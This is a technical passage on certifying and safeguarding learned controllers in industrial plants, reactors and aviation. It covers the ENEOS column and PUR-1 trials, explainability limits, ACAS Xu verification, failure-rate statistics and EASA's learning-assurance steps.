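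The safe boundary is much harder to find for a distillation column or a reactor core, because many quantities interact and engineers need a model to locate it. At PUR-1, Theos and colleagues compared their software's power predictions with measurements over two cycles from start-up to shutdown, and found an average difference of 9.2 per cent. The reactor automatically reduces power at 110 per cent of the operating level, so a monitor that relied on such predictions would have almost no room for error. However, the average includes periods of low power, when a small error is a large percentage.

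The fallback must also work from any state in which the learned controller might leave the plant. The PID loop would be a poor choice at 2.33 metres. With its Kp of 50 points per metre, the proportional term closes the valve by only 16.5 points. A valve that was 80 per cent open would still be 63.5 per cent open, and the tank may keep filling. The integral term may add to the error if it built up a wrong value while the loop was disconnected. Some aircraft manoeuvres and chemical reactions have states from which no fallback can recover, so the system has to switch to the fallback well before it reaches them.

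The monitor and the fallback can both fail to protect the system if they share a sensor with the learned controller. If the level gauge sticks at 2 metres, all three receive the same wrong number, and the monitor never switches to the fallback. Only the separate float switch still works. Sensor faults can have mundane causes. On the PUR-1 test rig, reflections from nearby objects caused occasional false readings from an ultrasonic position sensor until the team moved it and filtered its signal.

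Software can fail in a similar way. Grosvenor and colleagues note that the main worry with digital control equipment is a fault present in every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs. They also warn against using the learned model's confidence estimates to trigger switching, because these estimates get worse in conditions that differ from the training data, which is when switching matters most.

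### The ENEOS Materials distillation column

The longest-running public example of a learned controller directly operating equipment in a chemical plant is at Yokkaichi in Japan. The plant makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, and belonged to JSR Corporation until ENEOS Materials took over the business in April 2022. At one distillation column, operators used to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible to reduce the need for fresh steam. Weather changes kept upsetting the balance.

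JSR and Yokogawa started the project in August 2020 with a Japanese government subsidy. According to Yokogawa, they first built a simulator of the column and trained a controller on it by reinforcement learning. They then ran the controller on past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and on live data, and asked experienced operators whether its instructions made sense. The Yokogawa-sponsored Control Global article *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* adds that the engineers retrained the controller if its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear.

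For the next six months, the controller only gave advice. Operators reviewed its valve settings and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. The companies connected it to the valves only after this period. It then ran the column for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any product that failed its specification. At their old pace, operators would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time.

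Fixed rules limited what the controller could do, and the plant's alarms and interlocks (devices that block unsafe actions) stayed active. The control system also worked alongside separate emergency shutdown equipment. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Operators could switch the controller off at any time, and the companies had planned how to respond if it malfunctioned.

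After a maintenance shutdown, the trial resumed and ran for almost a year, while the outside temperature varied by about 40°C. In March 2023, Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the controller. Control Global reported in 2026 that the controller had been in use for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

Yokogawa explains in a footnote that the 40 per cent cut in steam use is relative to the steam used to maintain the liquid level under manual control. That may be only part of the steam the column consumes. If it were a quarter, the column's total steam use would have fallen by 10 per cent. Plant staff say they had tried and failed to automate the valves with conventional methods, which makes it less likely that a PID loop would have done as well, but the companies' accounts include no data from those attempts.

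All these figures come from the vendor and its customer. Yokogawa had started selling the technology as a service a month before it announced the adoption. Its accounts also differ about the model used after a maintenance shutdown. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during the shutdown, and presents this as a sign of robustness. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* says a new, more stable version began running in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both could be true if the old model would also have worked, but a reviewer would need to know which version produced which results.

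At one every 15 minutes, the controller made about 17,500 recommendations during its six months of advice. None of these accounts reports how many the operators rejected, or how often the fixed limits blocked a move after the controller took over. Both numbers would be more useful than the missing steam figure. Four years of routine production is still good evidence that a learned controller can do this job in this column, but it is weaker evidence about rare upsets, for statistical reasons.

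### The PUR-1 experiment

In July 2026 a team from Idaho National Laboratory, Purdue and the University of Illinois announced that it had automatically adjusted the power of PUR-1, a research reactor in Indiana, from Idaho. The laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes how the team first used an ordinary digital control loop and then added a reinforcement learning model. Computers in Idaho, the reactor and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia exchanged data in real time. The team wanted to hold the power steady by smoothing out small fluctuations.

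The model moved an auxiliary rod, and the reactor's safety systems could override the experiment at any time. The rod was probably the one on the test rig that Theos and colleagues describe, a sealed plastic container of indium foil on an aluminium arm. A motor raises and lowers the rod in the pool, slightly changing the number of neutrons in the core. Measurements leave the reactor's control system over a one-way link, and commands go only to the rig. With that design, the learned controller would have had no connection to the reactor's three regular control rods.

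If the rod counted as a movable experiment under the reactor's licence, it could change reactivity by at most 0.003. About 0.0075 of the neutrons in PUR-1 appear with a delay, typically of seconds. As long as total reactivity stays below that fraction, power changes slowly enough for control equipment to respond. Above it, power can multiply within a fraction of a second. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, moving an experiment worth 0.003 would make power rise by less than 12 per cent a second. This would trigger the automatic power reduction but not a shutdown. The licence also caps the reactor at 12 kilowatts of heat, while boiling at the fuel would start only at about 99 kilowatts.

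INL did not say how long the experiment lasted, how large the fluctuations were, or whether the learned model did better than the ordinary loop. It also did not name a specific approval. It said only that the approach fits the NRC's requirements because it works alongside the safety systems.

The licence, as amended up to December 2020, suggests how the team could have obtained permission. A university committee reviews new experiments, and the facility's director approves them in writing. A licensed operator must be in the reactor room during operation, and a general NRC rule requires that operator's consent before anyone moves other apparatus that may affect the reactor's power. An experiment that meets these conditions does not need separate NRC approval, so the run does not set a precedent for licensing a learned controller on a power reactor.

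This was direct control within very tight limits, despite the words "remote" and "autonomous". It is useful evidence that a control loop can work on a real reactor across three distant sites. It barely tested the learned model's safety, because the rod could do little damage whatever the model did. In Purdue University's *At Indiana's only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments*, Chatzidakis suggests that staff in one distant control room could cut costs by monitoring several reactors. This experiment could not show that saving, because PUR-1's licence conditions still require an operator in the room.

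### How authority grows unnoticed

A controller can gain authority without anyone applying for it, probably most often because operators stop checking its advice. If 10 of every 1,000 recommendations are bad and the operator rejects only one of the 1,000, the operator approves at least nine of the bad ones. A person still formally approves every action, but in practice the controller has almost direct control.

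People tend to rely too heavily on a computer aid even when they know it is imperfect. In a 1999 laboratory experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some students a mostly reliable aid for a simulated flight task. When the aid failed to flag an event, these students missed it far more often than students working without one. Professional operators have more training and more at stake, but years of working with the same system may also lead them to trust it more.

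The ENEOS operators had the right to stop their controller, but during the 35-day run several of them phoned a colleague to ask whether it was all right to stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Plant staff later described its reliability as 100 per cent. Their confidence may be justified, but it makes them less likely to intervene in time if the controller goes wrong.

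Operators may also be losing the ability to run the column without the controller. Switching it off means returning to conventional operation, which at this column meant adjusting two valves by hand every 15 minutes. After four years, some operators may never have done that for a full shift. Unless the plant schedules practice, the right to switch off the controller gradually becomes less useful, even though nobody has changed the safety case.

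Small technical changes can have the same effect. An engineer might widen the permitted valve range after a quiet year, or change "wait for approval" to "proceed unless someone objects within 30 seconds", which treats a distracted operator's silence as approval.

To guard against this, a reviewer can define the controller's authority by listing which valves it may move, how far and how fast, and how long it may run without a person's confirmation. Any change to that list should need the same approval as the original request. Where people approve individual actions, the company can record how often they refuse, and occasionally test in a simulator whether they notice a deliberately bad recommendation. If they rarely notice, the reviewer should assess the controller as if it acted without approval.

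## Judging a controller whose decisions cannot be explained

Once the limits of a controller's authority are clear, the reviewer has to judge how it will behave within them. Companies that want to use a learned controller offer several kinds of evidence about its behavior and often call all of it "explainability".

### Four kinds of evidence

At the water tank, a reviewer might ask for any of these:

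- An explanation of one output. The valve has just moved to 70 per cent open, and a software tool attributes most of the move to rising demand.
- A readable model. The controller is a short formula or a small set of rules, and an engineer can follow it from the sensor readings to the valve position.
- A proof about behaviour. A mathematical argument covers every possible set of readings with the level above 2.3 metres, and establishes that the network never opens the valve beyond 5 per cent there.
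- A measured failure rate. In a year of operation, the level reached the float switch twice.

Only the explanation and the readable model concern explainability. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition from the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, which calls an AI system explainable if it can express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand. In a safety argument, the stated factors must be the ones that actually produced the result, which this wording does not require.

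A controller can have any of these kinds of evidence without the others. A badly tuned PID loop is readable but may still overfill the tank. Engineers might prove that a network never overfills the tank even though nobody can explain why its output was 34 per cent rather than 36.

### Whether a reviewer needs an explanation

Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, want certification to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding". They argue that a performance record has limited validity outside the conditions that produced it, and that a model that relies on physically meaningful quantities is more likely to cope with new ones. Explanations also help after an accident, when investigators have to find the cause of the failure and decide who is liable.

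Suppose the tank's controller has learned to open the valve at six every morning because a customer's shift always started then in the training data. The controller passes every test until the customer changes the shift time. A correct explanation would have exposed the reliance on the clock beforehand. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, similarly argues that a model that makes correct predictions for the wrong reasons should count as unsafe.

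On the other hand, regulators license pilots and reactor operators based on examinations and simulator sessions, without explaining what happens in their brains. People can also be wrong about why they acted. A proof can make the controller's reasons irrelevant. If engineers have proved that the valve stays nearly shut above 2.3 metres for every combination of inputs, the proof also covers six in the morning. Vinuesa and colleagues accept that a perfect model would need no explanation, but consider such a model utopian.

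The comparison with pilots is limited because examiners have long experience of how people fail, but none of how a new network fails. A pilot's good performance in ten simulated emergencies helps them predict how that pilot would handle an eleventh, whereas a new network may handle ten well and do something bizarre in the next.

An explanation is therefore most useful where proofs and test records don't cover the controller's behaviour, such as in untested conditions. If a failed controller can only cause a shutdown or a spoiled batch, a measured failure rate and a sound protection system can be enough without an explanation. The case for requiring one is much stronger if no protection system could intervene. Only a correct explanation helps, because a wrong one may reassure the reviewer about behaviour that should cause concern.

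### Why SHAP values and saliency maps fall short

SHAP, one of the most common explanation methods, uses a formula from game theory to divide the credit for an output among the inputs. It starts from the network's average output, reveals the inputs one at a time, and credits each input with the change it causes. An input's credit depends on the order, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders.

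For example, suppose the average valve position is 50 per cent. The expected position is 45 per cent if only the water level is known, 65 per cent if only demand is known, and 70 per cent if both are known.

| Order | Credit to level | Credit to demand |
|---|---|---|
| Level first | −5 | +25 |
| Demand first | +5 | +15 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0 | +20 |

The two values add up to 20, the difference between 70 and the average of 50. The water level's value is zero because the level shifts the valve by 5 points in each order, but in opposite directions, so the two effects cancel. An engineer might wrongly conclude from the zero that the level has no influence on the valve. A reviewer also cannot tell from these numbers what the valve would do if the level rose by another centimetre, which is what reviewers most want to know.

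*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. Its theorem covers every method whose credits add up to the difference between the output and its baseline, and that gives each input the credit it would get alone when the inputs act separately. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, both meet these conditions. Among models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, there are infinitely many pairs of models that receive identical credits but behave in completely different ways near the case in question. Someone who uses only the credits to judge whether raising an input will raise the output is therefore not guaranteed to do better than a random guess.

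The theorem concerns the worst case, and a particular network may do better. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They attribute part of the problem to the baseline, which makes a credit depend on how the model behaves far from the case the user is asking about. As a simple alternative, they suggest running the model many times with slightly different inputs and observing the outputs. At the tank, an engineer can raise the level reading one centimetre at a time, hold the other readings fixed, and record the valve position.

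Correlated inputs are also a problem for SHAP. In a distillation column, for example, temperature and pressure tend to rise together, but the usual ways of calculating SHAP values feed the network combinations that never occur, such as high pressure with low temperature. The credit given to each input then partly reflects how the network behaves on those combinations. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, of the train and signalling manufacturer Alstom, warn that SHAP is likely to misrepresent a model whose inputs are correlated. They conclude that, for now, only models readable by design, such as small decision trees and linear formulas, give trustworthy explanations.

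That is sound advice where a simple model performs well enough, but a decision tree with 5,000 branches is hardly more readable than a network. Vinuesa and colleagues describe a possible compromise called symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that reproduces what a network has learned. The reviewer can read what runs the plant if the company installs the formula, but if the company keeps the network, the formula only approximates what the network does.

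Saliency maps do a similar job for cameras by colouring the parts of an image that most affected the output. In one example from Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, a map for a network that recognises trains highlights the wheel assembly. The map shows which part of the image mattered, but not how the network used it. Some maps do not establish even that, since several saliency methods still produced much the same maps when Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the coefficients of trained networks with random numbers in 2018.

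These tools are still useful for finding faults. If a map shows that an obstacle detector responds to the date stamp in the corner of the image, the reviewer has good reason to investigate. A sensible-looking map is much weaker evidence that the detector works, because a bad network can produce one too.

### What engineers have proved about collision-avoidance networks

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a system behaves, without needing to explain why a network does something. The best-studied example comes from aviation. ACAS X is a new collision-avoidance system, intended to replace the one that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. A version for uncrewed aircraft, ACAS Xu, also orders turns.

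The developers calculated the best order to give in each of a huge number of possible encounters and stored the results in tables. Even shrunk by a factor of about 180, the table for turns takes up more than 2 gigabytes, while a current GE Aerospace flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space.

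Each network has 300 units, and each unit either passes on its input or outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of active units, the network reduces to linear arithmetic, which a computer can check for a whole region of inputs at once. But 300 units allow up to 2^300 patterns, a 91-digit number. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that rules out most patterns without trying them. They used it to check ten properties of the early ACAS Xu networks, but the computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

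One property studied in this research is that the network orders a turn whenever the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A proof of this property covers every position and speed in the stated range, including those no tester would have tried. It does not establish that the aircraft will miss each other, because the turn may come too late or the network may order a turn the other way a second later.

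Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore analysed the networks and the moving aircraft together. They worked backwards from collisions:

1. They started with every situation in which the two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally, with no vertical separation.
2. A program calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and ran the networks to find the positions from which they would have ordered the manoeuvre that led to the collision.
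3. The program repeated this, second by second. If it ran out of earlier positions, the system was safe. If it reached an encounter that began more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, it had found a path from a normal start to a collision.

To keep the number of cases finite, the program rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed every order at once, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed. Even under these generous assumptions, they found collisions, and they confirmed that collisions also happened without the rounding. When they put stricter limits on the aircraft's own speed, they proved that the rounded version was safe.

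These networks were an early prototype, so the collisions are not evidence against the later standardised version of ACAS Xu. But a reviewer who receives a proof about single outputs should ask for one that also covers the plant or vehicle.

### Safety Nets

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center compared networks with the original table at every entry and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong. In service, the software checks this list of exceptions first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. The combined system therefore matches the table at every entry, however bad the network is, although a worse network needs a longer list.

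They tested this on two simplified open-source systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks got right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size, including exceptions | 4.8 MB | 223 MB |
| Training time on one workstation | 77 hours | 269 hours |

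Both systems would fit on the GE computer. At the measured speed of about 20 microseconds per query, checking all 2.2 million entries for turns takes less than a minute. Nobody can explain why the networks fail on the remaining 0.35 per cent, but an explanation is unnecessary.

The "100% correct" guarantee holds only at the table's entries, and real aircraft are nearly always between them. The software rounds each situation to the nearest entry, while the original system blends neighbouring entries, so the two can give different orders. The table for turns has 41 values for each angle, or about one every 9 degrees. An intruder 50,000 feet away could therefore be almost 4,000 feet to the side of where the software places it. A 2021 version of the idea proved agreement across continuous regions, but only for fixed speeds and aircraft at the same altitude.

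Christensen and colleagues also treat the table as correct by definition, so if an entry would lead to a collision, the Safety Net reproduces it. Their simplified version for turns fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second and needs 54,000 entries per network. They estimate that the real system's full range of conditions would need about 1.2 billion.

Checking every entry is possible because each of the networks for turns has only three inputs. The water tank's network has ten, and with 41 values for each input, there would be about 13 million billion combinations. Checking them all at 20 microseconds each would take about 8,500 years.

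An even more basic obstacle for most learned controllers is that no table of right answers exists. A company trains a network to run a distillation column because nobody could write down the best valve positions. Engineers can still try to prove limits, for example that the valve is nearly shut when the level is high. But as *Science of Safe AI* points out, formal verification works poorly on large models and on properties that have no mathematical form. "There is a person on the track" is one such property, because nobody can express it as a condition on pixel values.

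### What failure-free hours establish

Without a proof that covers the hazard, the reviewer has to count failures. Suppose a controller fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that a clean run still leaves plausible:

upper bound on λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a controller completes n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, a run without failures would happen less than one time in 20. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

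The learned controller at ENEOS Materials ran for 840 hours in its first trial without a manual takeover. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/840, or about 3.6 failures per 1,000 hours and 31 a year. The controller may be far more reliable than that, but a 35-day run is too short to establish it. A year without failures would lower the bound to 3 a year, and four years would lower it to 0.75.

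Critical equipment has to meet much stricter targets. The top safety level for railway equipment allows between one and ten dangerous failures per billion hours for each function. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues note that the Copenhagen metro applies this level to the equipment that controls train speed. To support a claim of one failure per billion hours, a controller would need to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand units running day and night about 340 years.

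Developers often report accuracy instead of failures per hour, and the two are easy to confuse. A controller that decides once a second with 99 per cent accuracy makes 36 wrong decisions an hour. Whether any of these is dangerous depends on the plant, so the applicant has to define a failure before the test begins.

A single failure raises the multiplier from 3 to about 4.7. Applicants will want to fix the fault and reset the failure count to zero, which is reasonable as long as they also reset the hours. The same applies whenever a company installs a retrained model.

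### Adding a protection system

A separate protection system makes the controller's own target much easier to meet. Suppose, as before, that the protection system fails to respond once in 1,000 demands, and that an accident happens only when it fails after the controller has failed:

accidents per year = controller failures per year × chance that protection fails

| Time without a controller failure | Upper bound on controller failures | Upper bound on accidents |
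|---|---|---|
| 840 hours | 31 a year | 0.03 a year |
| 1 year | 3 a year | 0.003 a year |
| 4 years | 0.75 a year | 0.00075 a year |
| 30 years | 0.1 a year | 0.0001 a year |

After one clean year, the upper bound on the accident rate is 0.003 a year, or one accident in about 330 years. That may be acceptable if the worst result is damaged equipment, but it is far too high for an accident that could kill many people.

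A reviewer can also work backwards from an acceptable accident rate to the failure rate allowed for the controller. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) recommends breaking a target for the whole system down into numerical requirements for the learned component. If the plant may have at most one such accident in 10,000 years, the controller may fail at most once in ten years. Demonstrating that takes 30 unit-years without a failure, which a company with ten similar plants could collect in three years. Another independent safeguard, such as a relief valve that fails one time in 100, would shorten the trial, because the bound after one year without a failure would be 0.00003 accidents a year, which is below the target.

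All these numbers depend on assumptions the reviewer has to check. The protection system must fail independently of the controller, as in the earlier calculation. Units must also fail independently of one another, but a heatwave could expose the same fault in ten copies of a frozen model on the same day.

Test results apply only while conditions stay as they were during the test. ENEOS's 840 hours fell in January and February, so they provided no evidence about summer. The later run of almost a year covered summer, but a new raw material or a larger pump would again create untested conditions. The 3/n rule gives a rate only for the mix of conditions that occurred. If a dangerous upset happens once in 20 years, a year without failures probably did not test the controller on one.

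The protection system must also face no more demands than its designers planned for. IEC 61511, the standard for process plants, classes a protection function as "low demand" if it has to act no more than once a year, and a failure rate such as one in 1,000 demands normally applies to that class. If the upper bound on the controller's failures is 3 a year, its protection function may not qualify. Lowering that bound to one would take three years without a failure.

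Meeting a numerical target for the failure rate may not be enough, because British law requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) treats these as two separate arguments. If a second float switch costs $500, the company may have to install it even though the tank already meets its target.

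### Simulated reactors

A thousand computers, each running a plant model at 1,000 times real speed, would simulate 340,000 years of operation in about four months. The resulting bound would apply only to the simulated plant, and two studies of reactor control illustrate how much a simulation can leave out.

Tunkle used reinforcement learning to train a controller for a simulated 22-megawatt microreactor, which changes power by rotating eight drums, each with a neutron absorber on one side. The controller trained on only one 200-second pattern of power changes. The results below are average errors as a percentage of full power.

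| Test | PID | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| 200 seconds, steep changes | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| 200 seconds, down to 30% power | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| 20,000 seconds | 0.0064 | 0.26 |

The learned controller made less than half the PID controller's error on the short tests, but about 40 times as much on the long one. Over several hours, the reactor builds up xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, and the training runs were too short for this to matter. The PID controller sets the speed of the drums, so it keeps turning them until the error is gone. The network had not learned to do this. Its average error on the long test was still small, at 0.26 per cent, and the PID controller had the largest momentary error in that test. But a reviewer who saw only the short tests would have drawn the wrong conclusion about steady running, which is how a reactor operates most of the time.

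The learned controller's advantage with noisy sensors also needs some qualification. Tunkle added random errors with a standard deviation of up to 5 per cent of full power and repeated the test 50 times at each noise level. The PID controller received the raw signal, whereas a real plant would probably filter it first. The learned controller also received the drum positions, which the PID controller did not use. A fairer test would give the PID controller a good filter.

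A network that could move each drum separately had the lowest error on the steep 200-second test, 0.13 per cent, but it moved the drums about two and a half times as much as the others did, partly by turning some in the opposite direction to the rest. In a real core this would heat some areas more than others. The simulator treated the whole core as a single point, so the opposing movements cancelled out and the network was not penalised for them. Over 20,000 seconds, its drums reached the ends of their travel and the average error rose to 2.2 per cent.

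### The model that settled on one strategy

In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) adapted a small language model with 360 million parameters to change the power of a simulated reactor. Given the current and desired power, the model outputs a position, time and speed for each of two groups of control rods. The simulator carries out the command and returns the final power.

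The team balanced the 100,000 training examples. In 30 per cent only group 1 moved, in 30 per cent only group 2, in 30 per cent both at once, and in 10 per cent one after the other. But in 2,000 test runs, the model moved only group 2 in 76 per cent of cases. Lee and colleagues believe it found the most reliable strategy. Group 2 started partly inserted, where a small movement has a large effect on power.

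Their results cast some doubt on this. A version trained on only 1,000 examples used group 2 alone even more often, in 78 per cent of runs, but less than half of those runs landed within 5 per cent of the target. The preference for group 2 appeared before its use was reliable, so it may partly come from the way language models favour likely outputs.

The team also trained a new version on two sets of starting positions. When group 1 started partly inserted, the use of group 2 alone fell from 80 to 47 per cent, and the use of group 1 alone rose from 18 to 41 per cent. This is decent evidence that the starting position causes much of the preference, and the team obtained it by changing an input and observing the output, much as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. However, the evidence concerns the new version, not the original model.

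Settling on one strategy makes a controller more predictable but leaves it with little practice at the alternatives. The original model tried to move both groups at once in 75 runs, and only 23 ended within 5 per cent of the target. If group 2 jammed, the model would have to rely on commands it rarely uses, and the study did not test that.

None of the 2,000 runs missed the target by more than 10 per cent. By the 3/n rule, the chance of such a miss could still be as high as 0.15 per cent per manoeuvre. At that rate, a reactor that changed power ten times a day would have five or six such misses a year. One passage in the paper gives the worst error as under 2 per cent. That cannot be right, because 53 runs missed by more than 5 per cent, so a reviewer would need the full list of errors.

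The model issues one command and cannot correct it, so these runs provide little evidence about continuous control. Lee and colleagues say that their results do not establish safety, because they did not test sensor faults, worn equipment or abnormal conditions. Tunkle also left severe accidents out of the simulation and assumed that all drums act at exact one-second intervals.

More runs in the same simulator would not fill these gaps. Computing time is better used introducing deliberate errors into the simulator, such as rods that respond 10 per cent less than expected, a sensor that drifts, or commands that arrive two seconds late. If the controller fails under these changes, the reviewer knows where to look. If it passes, the reviewer knows that its performance does not depend on a perfect model of the plant, but the failure rate still has to come from data on the plant itself.

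## Getting a learned component approved in aviation

Aviation regulators' usual checks on flight software miss most of what matters in a neural network, so they have begun to set out, step by step, what evidence a developer must provide for a trained model.

### Why the usual software standard fits badly

Flight software developers normally follow DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), a standard that both the FAA and EASA accept. They break each requirement into more detailed ones until every line of code traces to a requirement and every requirement to a test. For the water tank, one requirement might be "shut the inlet when the level passes 2.5 metres". One line of code would compare the level with 2.5, and testers would try 2.49 and 2.51. The developers would have to justify or delete any line that traced to no requirement.

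The code that runs a neural network passes this check easily, since it does little more than multiply and add. But none of the 4,929 coefficients in the tank's network traces to a requirement. DO-178C also has developers measure how much of the code their tests ran, to find branches that no test reached. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) points out that every input exercises all of a network's units to some degree, so a single test can score 100 per cent. One test with the water at 2 metres would satisfy the measure without showing what the valve does at 2.4 metres.

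A network may also give slightly different results in the aircraft than it did in training, because developers train it on powerful computers and then run it on a small one on board.

How strictly DO-178C applies depends on the software's design assurance level, which engineers set by the worst effect a failure could have. The table gives the usual failure targets for systems on large aircraft and the failure-free hours needed to demonstrate each one by the 3/n rule.

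| Assurance level | Worst effect of a failure | Target rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| C | Major, such as a much higher crew workload | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| D | Minor, such as a slightly higher crew workload | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

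Developers of ordinary software don't have to collect these hours, because DO-178C sets no failure rate for code. It requires a stricter process at higher levels, from 26 objectives at level D to 71 at level A. Developers learn less about a trained network from that process, so they have to rely more on measured performance. Collecting enough hours to do so is feasible at level D and perhaps at level C. A hundred aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would collect the hours for level C in one year, but would need a century for level B.

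According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept no learned components at levels A or B. It will also accept only offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers before it enters service. A network doesn't qualify for a lower level just because it is a small part of a larger system.

### EASA's steps, applied to a landing aid

Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists visual landing among the uses of AI that the agency is considering. The FAA has also studied visual landing in flight tests with the Swiss company Daedalean, which Aviation Week describes in *FAA, Daedalean Study Machine-Learning In Avionics*.

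Suppose a company wants to sell such an aid for light aircraft. A camera films the runway, a neural network finds the runway's four corners in the image, and ordinary code calculates the aircraft's position from them. A display then shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path. The numbers below are illustrative, but the steps follow EASA's guidance.

The company first classifies the application. EASA's levels depend on how people and the AI share the work, and Level 0 covers AI that has no link to decisions.

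| AI level | Who decides and acts | The landing aid at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1, assistance | The person, with information or advice from the AI | Displays guidance while the pilot flies |
| 2, human-AI teaming | The AI acts automatically under a person's oversight | Steers through the autopilot while the pilot supervises |
| 3, advanced automation | The AI, with little or no human intervention in real time | Lands the aircraft without a pilot's help |

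The AI level does not determine the assurance level. Even a Level 1 display is critical if the pilot has nothing else to rely on. In daylight, a pilot who can see the runway would probably notice bad guidance and abandon the landing, so the company might argue for assurance level C. In thick fog, the same error could cause a crash, so the aid would need level A, and EASA would not yet accept a learned component at that level.

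The company therefore declares a narrow operating domain: paved runways with white markings, in daylight, without snow, with at least 5 kilometres of visibility, during the last 3 nautical miles of the approach. This excludes most of the conditions in which pilots need help. The aid could still be useful at small airfields without guidance lights, where pilots can misjudge how steeply they are descending. The company also has to explain how the pilot or the aid will detect that the aircraft has left the domain. A clock can show whether it is daytime, but the pilot may have to judge whether there is snow on the runway.

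The next step, learning assurance, takes the most work. In EASA's definition, it covers the planned actions that justify confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements and copes with new inputs. Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, with design going down one side and testing coming up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. For the landing aid, the company would have to:

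- define which runways, weather and sun angles the data must cover, and check that it does;
- keep separate data for training, for tuning and for the final test;
- put a numerical bound on how much worse the model may do on images it has not seen;
- test it with glare, image noise and a dirty lens;
- demonstrate that the version on the aircraft's computer performs as well as the trained one;
- record which data and which training run produced each version.

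Counting images instead of approaches can overstate the results of the final test, because consecutive images are nearly identical. A light aircraft flying at 90 knots covers 3 nautical miles in two minutes, during which a camera taking 20 images a second records 2,400 images. A thousand approaches give 2.4 million. If none of these images leads to dangerous guidance, treating each as a separate trial would put the failure rate below about 1.3 per million images under the 3/n rule. But the company has only 1,000 trials, so the bound is 0.3 per cent per approach. If 50 of those approaches were into a low sun, the bound for a low sun is 6 per cent.

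The company should also keep each runway's images in only one of the three datasets, because otherwise the model could do well in the test by recognising the airfield. EASA's guidance allows applicants to support test results with theoretical bounds based on a model's complexity, but for large networks the bounds are often so loose that they permit an error rate close to 100 per cent.

Next is explainability, where EASA distinguishes between what engineers need and what pilots need. Engineers might use a saliency map to check whether the network relies on a road beside the runway. The pilot's display could outline what the network has identified as the runway. The outline does not explain how the network identified it, but the pilot can see immediately if the outline is around a taxiway instead. The aid also has to record data for accident investigators and in-service monitoring.

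The human-factors requirements concern whether the pilot can do what the safety case assumes. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The company could test this by putting pilots in a simulator, shifting the guidance onto a parallel taxiway and counting how many notice in time. If few do, the argument for assurance level C fails, because it depends on the pilot catching such errors.

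The last step is to reduce the risk that remains because nobody fully understands the network. Suppose the company adds a monitor that compares the calculated position with GPS and blanks the display if they disagree. If the monitor misses one bad approach in 100, the bound falls from 0.3 to 0.003 per cent, or one undetected error in about 33,000 approaches. With one approach per flight hour, that is still three times the table's rate for level C. Meeting the target would take 3,000 clean approaches rather than 1,000.

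This monitor also weakens the case for buying the aid. GPS can already guide aircraft to many runways, and a camera is most valuable when someone is jamming the signal, which is when the monitor stops working. The company would have to find another independent check or stop advertising the aid as a backup for GPS.

### What EASA has adopted

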